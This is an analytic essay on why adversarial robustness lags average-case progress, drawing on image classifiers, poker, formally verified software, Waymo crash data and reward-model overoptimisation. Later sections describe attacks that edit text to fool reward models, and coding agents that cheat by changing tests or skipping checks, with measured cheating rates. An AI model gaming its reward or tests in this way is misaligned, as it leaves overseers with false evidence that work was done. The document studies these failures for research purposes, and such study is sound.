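Shortages of data, parameters or computation may explain why adversarial training falls short, but ordinary training produces almost no robustness in the first place. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute this to patterns that predict labels well but that a small alteration can reverse. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. It is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed alteration:

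$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A dog's ears or tail might be a robust feature. Other useful features are too faint for people to notice, and an attacker can alter them to indicate the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards both kinds equally, because both raise average accuracy.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to a chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. An image that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

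| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered and relabelled with a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered and relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Under the fixed rule, every dog image might be labelled "cat", so a network that relied on visible shapes would learn to call real dogs cats. The new network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help classify real photographs. If an ordinary network's errors were only accidental blind spots, training on the altered images should have taught the new network nothing useful.

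Ilyas and colleagues also made a set of training images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy under attack. This suggests the fragility comes largely from patterns in the data and not only from the training method.

Some adversarial examples do not use such patterns. Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations from which a new network could not learn to classify real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these examples "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular trained model.

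The feature explanation supports premise 4 more than it competes with it. A pattern can raise average-case performance while lowering worst-case performance, so whether a network should use it depends on the measure. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use these patterns too if they could see them. Using them is not a mistake for someone who needs only average accuracy.

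### A trade-off with accuracy

A robust classifier has to give up some accuracy if fragile patterns carry information that robust ones lack. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for an artificial task. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. With 10,000 weak features, for example, each could be drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

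A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.06 can flip the sign of its mean, and the average then has the right sign only 0.1% of the time.

Every highly accurate classifier has this problem. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of ordinary inputs. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the classifier can be wrong on at most a fifth of those because its total error is only 1%. On the rest, it follows the weak features and gets the label right.

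The attacker takes an input whose strong feature is right and reverses the weak features. The result looks just like an ordinary input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier therefore assigns it to the other class at least four times out of five. Since the strong feature is right on 95% of inputs, accuracy under attack is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

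More data, parameters or computation cannot raise these limits, because the limits apply even to a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on such tasks, a standard linear method trained on unlimited data has more than 99% ordinary accuracy but less than 1% accuracy under attack. Ordinary training can therefore fail under attack even without a shortage of data.

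Researchers disagree about whether such a trade-off is unavoidable for photographs. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) attributes it to the usual definition of robust error, which compares the network's answer on an altered image with the correct answer for the original. Ilyas and colleagues describe similar artificial tasks where perfect accuracy and perfect robustness are both possible, though ordinary training does not find the robust solution. In Howe and colleagues' experiments on text, adversarial training usually did not reduce ordinary accuracy.

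The worst-case explanation does not require robust networks to be less accurate on unaltered photographs. The robust record holder's lower accuracy on them is consistent with a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but it could also reflect the limits of current training methods. A network that matched the best accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs and kept nearly all of it under attack would rule out a substantial trade-off on that dataset.

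### Altered images that mislead people

Perfect robustness may also be the wrong target. Tests usually assume that a small alteration never changes the right answer. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that a mistake is hard to define for an altered image, because the image may no longer correspond to any real scene. They also tested whether alterations designed to fool networks could influence people.

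They showed 38 people images for about 63 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They had computed the alterations to the images using ten networks, to which they had added a layer that blurs images somewhat as the eye does. As a control, they turned each alteration upside down before adding it to the image, so that it was equally strong but no longer matched the picture. The original alterations influenced people's answers. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) estimates that, in an experiment with the same design, people made errors 4 to 9 percentage points more often with the original alterations than with the control.

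Veerabadran and colleagues also ran three experiments without a time limit, each with nearly 400 people. Participants saw two altered versions of the same image and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. They chose the same version as the networks about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. This effect is real but tiny compared with an ordinary network's loss of more than 90 points of accuracy.

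Adversarially trained networks can produce image alterations that affect people much more strongly. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo showed people altered images for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. At the largest alteration size in their main tests, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original image. When the alterations were designed to produce a particular wrong answer, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size designed on an ordinary network had almost no effect.

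These alterations were larger than standard tests allow. Spread evenly over an image, the largest would change each pixel value by about 20/255 of its range, five times the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. It also took alterations about twice as large to disrupt people as much as the adversarially trained networks. Gaziv and colleagues therefore found that people can be vulnerable too, but not that they are as vulnerable as the networks.

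Smaller alterations can sometimes change what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an informal test with only two images, both altered within the standard limit of 8/255. Most of a lecture audience, choosing from a short list of answers, mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the model had. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks on other adversarial images fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for factors such as the choice of images and possible answers.

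When Bartoldson and colleagues removed ambiguous images from CIFAR-10, people's lead over the best network did not shrink, which suggests that those images don't explain the gap. Faulty targets matter more for chatbot requests where people disagree about whether the model should refuse.

### Less money and weaker incentives

A company's customers experience average performance every day, but may not notice poor robustness unless someone attacks the system. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to spend more on average performance. Network sizes reflect this. When Bubeck and Sellke suggested in 2021 that robust ImageNet networks might need at least 10 billion parameters, the largest ones had about 1 billion. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion.

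Training compute shows a similar imbalance. Madaan and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter research model on 2 trillion tokens, which took about $8\times10^{23}$ operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. That is hundreds of times as much as the record CIFAR-10 run, even though the model was not a leading commercial one.

Spending more on the same methods would not close the CIFAR-10 gap. At the rate implied by Bartoldson and colleagues' estimates, 1,000 times as much compute would add less than six points. More money could pay for better methods, which have contributed much of the past progress, but nobody can predict how much they would help.

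Neglect explains part of how large the gap is. If it were the whole explanation, attacks should stop working where developers invest heavily in defence. Investment in the safeguards of 2026 made attacks take much more effort, but skilled attackers still found new ones. The worst-case measure helps explain why spending has not yet removed the gap.

### Worst-case performance as a kind of difficulty

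If robust performance needs more data, parameters or computation than ordinary performance, worst-case performance may be a kind of difficulty rather than an alternative to it. In that case, the contrast in premise 4 holds only if "difficulty" means difficulty for humans.

Schmidt and colleagues provide a simple example. Besides the task with normal noise, they studied one in which every number in an input is $+1$ or $-1$, like a black-and-white image, and noise flips some of the signs. The table compares how many examples each task needs for 99% accuracy when the attacker's limit $\epsilon$ is a small constant, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

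| Task | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal noise | 1 example | About $\sqrt{d}$ examples |
| Signs only | 1 example | 1 example |

The tasks are equally easy when judged by ordinary accuracy. Under attack, the number of examples needed grows with $d$ on the first task but not on the second, where a classifier can undo the attack by rounding each number to $+1$ or $-1$. The need for extra examples therefore depends on both the measure and the task. In general, it can't be attributed to just one of them, although one can still ask what happens when only one changes.

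A defender of premise 4 could reply that difficulty explains very little by itself. Almost any unsolved problem is difficult in some sense, so saying that robustness stayed open because it was difficult is close to repeating that it stayed open. The worst-case measure at least gives a source for the difficulty, because a system has to be right on every allowed alteration, including those that reverse patterns it uses. This explanation also predicts that the same network will do well on the same photographs when the alterations are random, which the CIFAR-10 experiments confirmed.

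The worst-case measure can still be a cause of the gap, as that reply argues, but knowing only that a measure is worst-case does not tell a developer which gaps will resist scaling. A worst-case gap might close with more data or a larger network, or it might need a new algorithm. It might also never close, either because the most accurate classifier is necessarily fragile or because some inputs have no right answer.

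The theorems also assume that the set of allowed alterations is fixed and known, which is not true of attacks on a language model. The task changes whenever attackers find a new method, so this part of the worst-case problem is harder to express as a required amount of data or computation.

Premise 4 therefore has to omit the words "and not the difficulty of the task". The revised premise is that the gaps that closed were mostly in average-case performance, and that requiring a system to withstand search can make the same task much harder. The added difficulty ranges from almost nothing to more computation than anyone can perform, so researchers have to measure it for each task.

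## Cases that test the distinction: poker, verified software, driverless cars and reward hacking

The evidence for the revised premise comes mostly from attacks on image classifiers, language models and Go programs. If these gaps are hard to close because the system must withstand a search for its failures, the same distinction should predict what happens elsewhere. Researchers have closed worst-case gaps in one form of poker and in some ordinary software. Driverless cars fail without anyone searching for their failures. Language models themselves search for flaws in a scoring system when training rewards them for exploiting those flaws.

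### A poker strategy that no opponent can beat by much

Heads-up limit hold'em is a form of poker with two players and fixed bet sizes. In 2015 Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* that they had "essentially weakly solved" the game, meaning they had computed a strategy that comes very close to the best result any strategy can guarantee.

Their measure was exploitability, the average amount a strategy loses per hand to an opponent who plays the best possible counter-strategy. Let $\sigma$ be the strategy, $\tau$ an opponent's strategy, and $u(\sigma,\tau)$ the average winnings of $\sigma$ per hand when the players take turns as dealer. Then

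$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma)=-\min_{\tau}\,u(\sigma,\tau).$$

Exploitability is a worst-case measure because the minimum covers every possible opponent, including one who knows $\sigma$ completely. That opponent knows how often the player bluffs with a given hand, but not whether the player is bluffing this time. A perfect strategy has an exploitability of zero.

The strategy's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets. A player who always folded would lose 750 thousandths per hand. Suppose someone played the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Over these 61 million hands, they would win about 60,000 big blinds on average, but luck would typically move the total by about 39,000 in either direction. The strategy would have a 5% chance of finishing ahead of this opponent,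 according to lecture slides from Swarthmore College.

A computer can calculate exploitability exactly by working backwards through the game and finding the opponent's best reply at every point. No new opponent can therefore make the poker strategy lose more than that amount on average, whereas a better attack can lower a classifier's measured robust accuracy.

### How regret minimisation works

The program improved by playing against itself. At each decision point, it kept a running total for every action, called the action's regret, of how much more it would have won there by always choosing that action. After $T$ rounds, the regret for action $a$ is

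$$R_T(a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(a)-u_t(\sigma_t)\big],$$

where $u_t(a)$ is the value of the action in round $t$ and $u_t(\sigma_t)$ is the value of the mixture of actions the program used. In the next round, the program chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If the regrets are 3 for raising, 1 for calling and −2 for folding, it raises 75% of the time, calls 25% of the time and never folds.

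The program also weights each value by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices are to lead to that decision point. It can then reduce regret over the whole game by reducing it at each point separately.

Low regret leads to low exploitability because one player's winnings are the other's losses. If neither player could have won more than $\epsilon$ extra per round by switching to any single fixed strategy, then the averages of the strategies they used over all rounds have an exploitability of at most $\epsilon$. Over $T$ rounds, $\epsilon$ is guaranteed to shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so playing four times as many rounds cuts the guaranteed limit at least in half.

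Bowling and colleagues used a faster version called CFR+, which resets negative regrets to zero after every round. In the example above, if folding would have gained 1 in the next round, its regret becomes 1 instead of −1, and the program starts to fold sometimes. The full calculation ran on 4,800 processors for 68 days.

Poker is therefore a counterexample to the idea that a gap will resist scaling whenever it is measured by worst-case performance. More computation lowered the program's worst-case loss at a mathematically guaranteed rate, which also contradicts the strong reading of premise 3. But the program's developers had two advantages that developers of image classifiers lack. The rules of poker define exactly what each player may do and who wins, and the game is small enough for the program to work on every one of its more than $10^{13}$ decision points. The compressed data took up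 about 11 terabytes.

Go also has exact rules, and Go programs also train against themselves, but the game has about $10^{170}$ legal positions. A program sees only a tiny share of them in training, so an attacker can look for mistakes in the rest. The poker result does not extend far even within poker. Preposterous Universe's *A Simple Form of Poker “Essentially” Solved* points out that people almost never play the heads-up limit game, and that the forms they do play, with unlimited bets or more players, are much harder to solve.

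### Software with machine-checked proofs

Ordinary software can likewise pass random tests and still fail under deliberate attack. Developers often test a program by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing finds many errors, but it cannot show that none are left. The number of possible inputs of up to 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, and an attacker needs only one input that works.

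Formal verification replaces the tests with a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated requirement on every allowed input. Suppose a program copies a message, one character at a time, into a space for 100 characters. An attacker might send a longer message to overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. To rule this out, a proof first shows that the counter tracking the program's position in the space starts below 100. It then shows that if the counter is below 100 before one step, the program either stops or keeps it below 100 for the next. By induction, no message of any length can make the program write outside the space.

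Such proofs used to take a lot of work. seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or 23 lines of proof per line of code.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on widely used open-source software. The team turned existing fuzz tests, which check that a library doesn't crash on a given input, into requirements that it not crash on any input below a size limit.

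EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limit as 64 megabytes and describes the property as a normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. While working on the proofs, Claude also found errors that years of fuzzing had missed. OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology site, reports hundreds of these errors, including an overflow in libexpat, a library for reading structured text files.

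### How better average performance made proofs cheaper

Scaling helped make these libraries safer indirectly, by making language models better at writing proofs. The libraries themselves contain no neural network. A model can make many mistakes while writing a proof without weakening the result, because a small program called a proof checker examines every step. If a step is false, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models for this reason.

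Repeated attempts at a proof help, as they do whenever users can check the answers. The finished proof covers every allowed input, including those an attacker would choose, so better average performance at writing proofs can lead to a guarantee about a program's worst case.

Other projects use models in the same way. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about the complete behaviour of a Linux program on x86, the most common type of processor in personal computers. The companies combined leading models with guidance from human experts.

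The comparison with seL4 exaggerates the drop in cost. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, while most of Claude's proofs show only that a test program does not crash. A library that never crashes can still return a wrong answer or reveal a password. The proofs also rely on a mathematical model of a processor and operating system, so an error in that model could leave a real machine exposed.

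Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs, partly because people use the term "formally verified" for very different things. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs have become easier to produce, the main difficulty has become writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. Their employer, a verification company, has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is consistent with the evidence on chatbots. Nobody can write an exact requirement that separates harmful advice from harmless advice, so a proof checker cannot rule out jailbreaks.

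Verified software therefore narrows premise 3. Scaling can defeat search indirectly when people can state the requirement exactly and a machine can check the proof. Verified software also gives engineers a reason to move security decisions out of a language model and into ordinary code, such as a filter that blocks the payroll file.

### Driverless cars and failures without an attacker

Premise 1 predicts that performance will improve when nobody is searching for failures. Driverless cars are a good test because companies measure their performance on real roads. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers.

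The table shows how this comparison has changed. The first row comes from eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025), which describes an analysis by the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin. The other rows come from Waymo's own updates.

| Driverless miles covered | Reduction in crashes with any injury | Reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100 million | 80% | 91% |
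| 170 million | 82% | 92% |
| 220 million | 82% | 94% |
| 271 million | 82% | 95% |

Serious crashes seem to have fallen steadily, from 9% of the human rate to 5%, but Waymo's figures imply only three such crashes in 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The reduction in crashes with any injury is based on far more crashes and has hardly changed. Each row also includes all the earlier miles, so a recent improvement would show up slowly.

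One possible reason for the lack of change is that other drivers cause many of the remaining crashes. Waymo counts every crash its cars are involved in, whoever was at fault. Its cars have 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers do, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car cannot always avoid being hit from behind, so better driving software may be unable to reduce this rate below a certain level.

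An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group, also found a large benefit. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the reduction as 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show the largest reduction in San Francisco, at 90%, compared with 71% in Phoenix and 65% in Los Angeles. The size of the benefit therefore depends on which crashes researchers count and which drivers they use for comparison.

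### The construction zones of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. A company spokesperson said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

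Waymo had already restricted freeway rides after similar incidents in May, then made corrections and gradually brought the rides back from late July. Its cars then entered construction zones again. These were ordinary failures in unusual conditions, because nobody had arranged the cones to confuse the cars.

No one could have predicted from the injury statistics that the cars would enter construction zones. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets but not freeways, and a car that enters a construction zone without hitting anything doesn't add to the crash rate. Even a measure that included such events might hide them, because construction closures make up a small share of all driving.

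The cars also run the same software, so their mistakes are not independent. If one car misreads a set of cones, the next may do the same, as the three cars near Burlingame did. Human drivers make different mistakes from one another. An average over millions of miles is the same whether 100 errors are spread over 100 places or all happen at a single closure, but the second case is much more dangerous for the people working there.

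This case supports the distinction in one respect, because a rare failure stays rare when no attacker is trying to cause it. Waymo drove more than 4 million miles a week in early 2026. At that rate, a failure that happens once in a billion miles would occur about once every five years, but an attacker who could recreate the conditions could cause it without waiting that long.

But the case also shows the limits of premise 1. Average performance can improve without every kind of error becoming less common, and a known problem can return after a repair even when nobody is exploiting it. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so data from older miles may not reflect how the present system performs. He thinks the cars will have to be far safer than human drivers as the service expands.

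### Optimising against a reward model

In the remaining cases, the training process does the searching. Developers often train a language model to write answers that score highly with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. If the reward model overrates long answers, training will make the answers longer, whether or not people like them. This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure without doing the intended task.

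In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this develops. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, and optimised a language model against these smaller models.

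They used two optimisation methods. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers from the language model and keeps the one the imitation scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's parameters step by step to raise the scores the imitation gives its answers. With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell, even though the imitation's scores kept rising.

To measure how far optimisation had gone, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a number that grows as the optimised model's answers become less like the original model's. Let $d$ be its square root. The gold reward followed these two formulas:

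$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly errors in the reward model reduce it later. For best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d=\alpha/\beta$. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

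Gao and colleagues worked out the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results well when they tested it with up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, although another simple curve fits about equally well.

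Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and the decline was smooth. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a steady improvement in robustness. As an illustration, suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-$n$. The peak is then at $d=2$, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. If a larger reward model reduces $\beta$ by a third, the peak moves to $d=3$, or about 22,000 answers. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more blind sampling before the peak.

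It does less against a search that learns as it goes. In best-of-$n$, $d$ grows only with the square root of the logarithm of $n$, while in reinforcement learning it grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Going from $d=1$ to $d=3$ means increasing the number of answers from about 6 to 22,000 in best-of-$n$, but only about tripling the number of steps in reinforcement learning. The distances are not directly comparable, because reinforcement learning needs a larger $d$ for the same gain, but it can keep increasing $d$ with little extra computation.

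The experiments count against the strong reading of premise 3, because larger reward models withstood the same amount of optimisation better. They also weaken premise 2. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same average error would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. If they are right, average error helps predict how well a reward model will withstand this kind of optimisation. Ford and colleagues found something similar for image classifiers in random noise.

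The evidence has limits. All the reward models shared the gold model's basic design, so their errors may have been unusually similar to its own. More training data also helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments did not produce an explicit scaling law for the amount of data. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of language model, and the larger one did not exploit the reward model more. They warn, however, that a more capable model might learn to manipulate its reward deliberately, in which case their formulas might fail.

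### Direct attacks on reward models

A more hostile test gives a different result. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, gave an attacking program pairs of answers that a reward model had ranked correctly. The program edited the worse answer. At each of up to 512 steps, it scored 256 new versions and kept the best ones. The attack succeeded if the edited answer scored higher than the better one.

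The team compared three strong reward models from the same family, with about 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. None had undergone adversarial training, as far as the team knew. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to attack. In another test, the program inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer, and the larger the model, the more often the score went up.

The results probably differ from those of the 2022 experiments because the two searches could reach different texts. Best-of-$n$ can choose only from answers that the language model would write anyway. The attacking program could replace or misspell any word, so it could produce strange texts unlike any ordinary training example. A larger reward model may judge plausible answers better without judging strange ones better. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that Gao and colleagues'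 result does not extend to every kind of attack.

Adversarial training helped more reliably. The table shows results for a separate reward model with 3 billion parameters. Failed attacks count as 512 steps in the average.

| Attack | Success, ordinary training | Success, adversarial training | Average steps, ordinary training | Average steps, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple spelling and word changes | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
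| Word swaps guided by the gradient | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Plausible word swaps | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |
| Inserted sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Adversarial training made every attack harder, but the swaps that kept the text readable still worked almost every time. This is consistent with the weak reading of premise 3 and with the experiments on text classifiers, where targeted training helped more reliably than increasing model size.

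The improvement also helped in normal training. Tamber and colleagues trained language models against both kinds of reward model and used an AI judge to compare the answers. In one comparison, the judge chose the model trained with the more robust reward model 46.5% of the time and the other 42.5%, with ties in the rest. This small but statistically significant gain suggests that resistance to artificial attacks also reduces reward hacking during training.

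### Agents that cheat on their tasks

Reward hacking can also appear in finished products. A coding agent might change a test so that its faulty program passes, or skip a check it was supposed to run. NIST explains that developers have to design training tasks carefully, because a model that gets high rewards for an unintended solution may learn to use it.

Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the newest of the 20 models it lists, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

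These rates differ by a factor of about 23, and scale alone does not seem to explain the differences. The two OpenAI models have similar rates, while the two Gemini 4 models differ by more than a factor of two. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks with tempting shortcuts. Reward hacking rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model, and varied sharply with how the models were trained after pretraining.

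Reward hacking involves both worst-case and average-case performance. During training, the model searches for weaknesses in the scoring system, so that system needs good worst-case performance. Once the model is in use, its cheating rate is an average over ordinary tasks. Developers can measure that rate, find the scenarios where the model cheats and train it to stop. Some models have reached rates near 1%, perhaps because developers don't have to anticipate an attacker's next idea.

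A low rate does not show that the scoring systems have become secure. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, 2026) studied past incidents in which agents got high benchmark scores without doing the task, and identified eight recurring flaws. They then built a system in which coding agents search benchmarks for these flaws before anyone relies on the scores. They argue that benchmarks should be "secure by design". A benchmark that gave older models a fair average score can become unreliable when a more capable model starts looking for shortcuts.

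The distinction predicts that reward hacking will persist wherever training searches against a flawed measure. The falling $\beta$ and the low cheating rates of some models limit that prediction, because flaws can become harder to find and developers can reduce the resulting behaviour. As with jailbreaks, training against the specific behaviour has a more consistent effect than model size.

### Are the exceptions explained away?

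A sceptic might object that this reasoning can explain away any counterexample to the distinction. Defenders of the distinction can say that a worst-case gap closed because the problem had an exact specification, and that cars keep entering construction zones without any attacker because the conditions are rare.

The objection is correct about the original claim. Limit poker and verified software show that a worst-case measure is not enough to keep a gap open. The poker result was already eight years old when FAR.AI raised the possibility of a lasting lag in worst-case robustness. The construction zones are a smaller problem for the claim, since premise 1 concerns average error and not each rare situation, but they do show that progress can be slow even without an attacker.

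A narrower rule is that a worst-case gap can close when people can define success exactly and have a method that covers every allowed input. The table applies this rule to cases from different fields.

| Case | Exact definition of success | Method that covers every allowed input | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash tables with a secret random function | Yes | Yes, by proof | Closed |
| Heads-up limit poker | Yes | Yes, by working through the whole game | Closed to within 0.001 big blinds per hand |
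| Crashes in the verified test programs | Yes | Yes, by proof | Closed within the modelled environment |
| Go programs | Yes | No | Open |
| CIFAR-10 with a pixel limit of 8/255 | Nearly | No, for accurate networks | Open |
| Jailbreaks of chatbots | No | No | Open |

The rule fits all six cases, but this is weak support because their outcomes were already known. The condition about a method is also close to circular, since having a method that covers every input is almost the same as having closed the gap. The condition about an exact definition is more informative because people can check it before they know how a problem will turn out. They can also often estimate whether a problem is small enough to work through completely.

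Future results could also count against the rule. It would be wrong if, without an exact definition of harmful help, larger chatbots became so robust that skilled attackers with growing budgets could no longer break them. It would be incomplete if an exactly defined problem as large as Go became secure through scale, without a proof or exhaustive calculation. If the rule is right, memory errors in verified software should become much rarer over the next few years as proofs become easier to produce, while jailbreaks that depend on ambiguous requests should continue to work on chatbots built with the same models.
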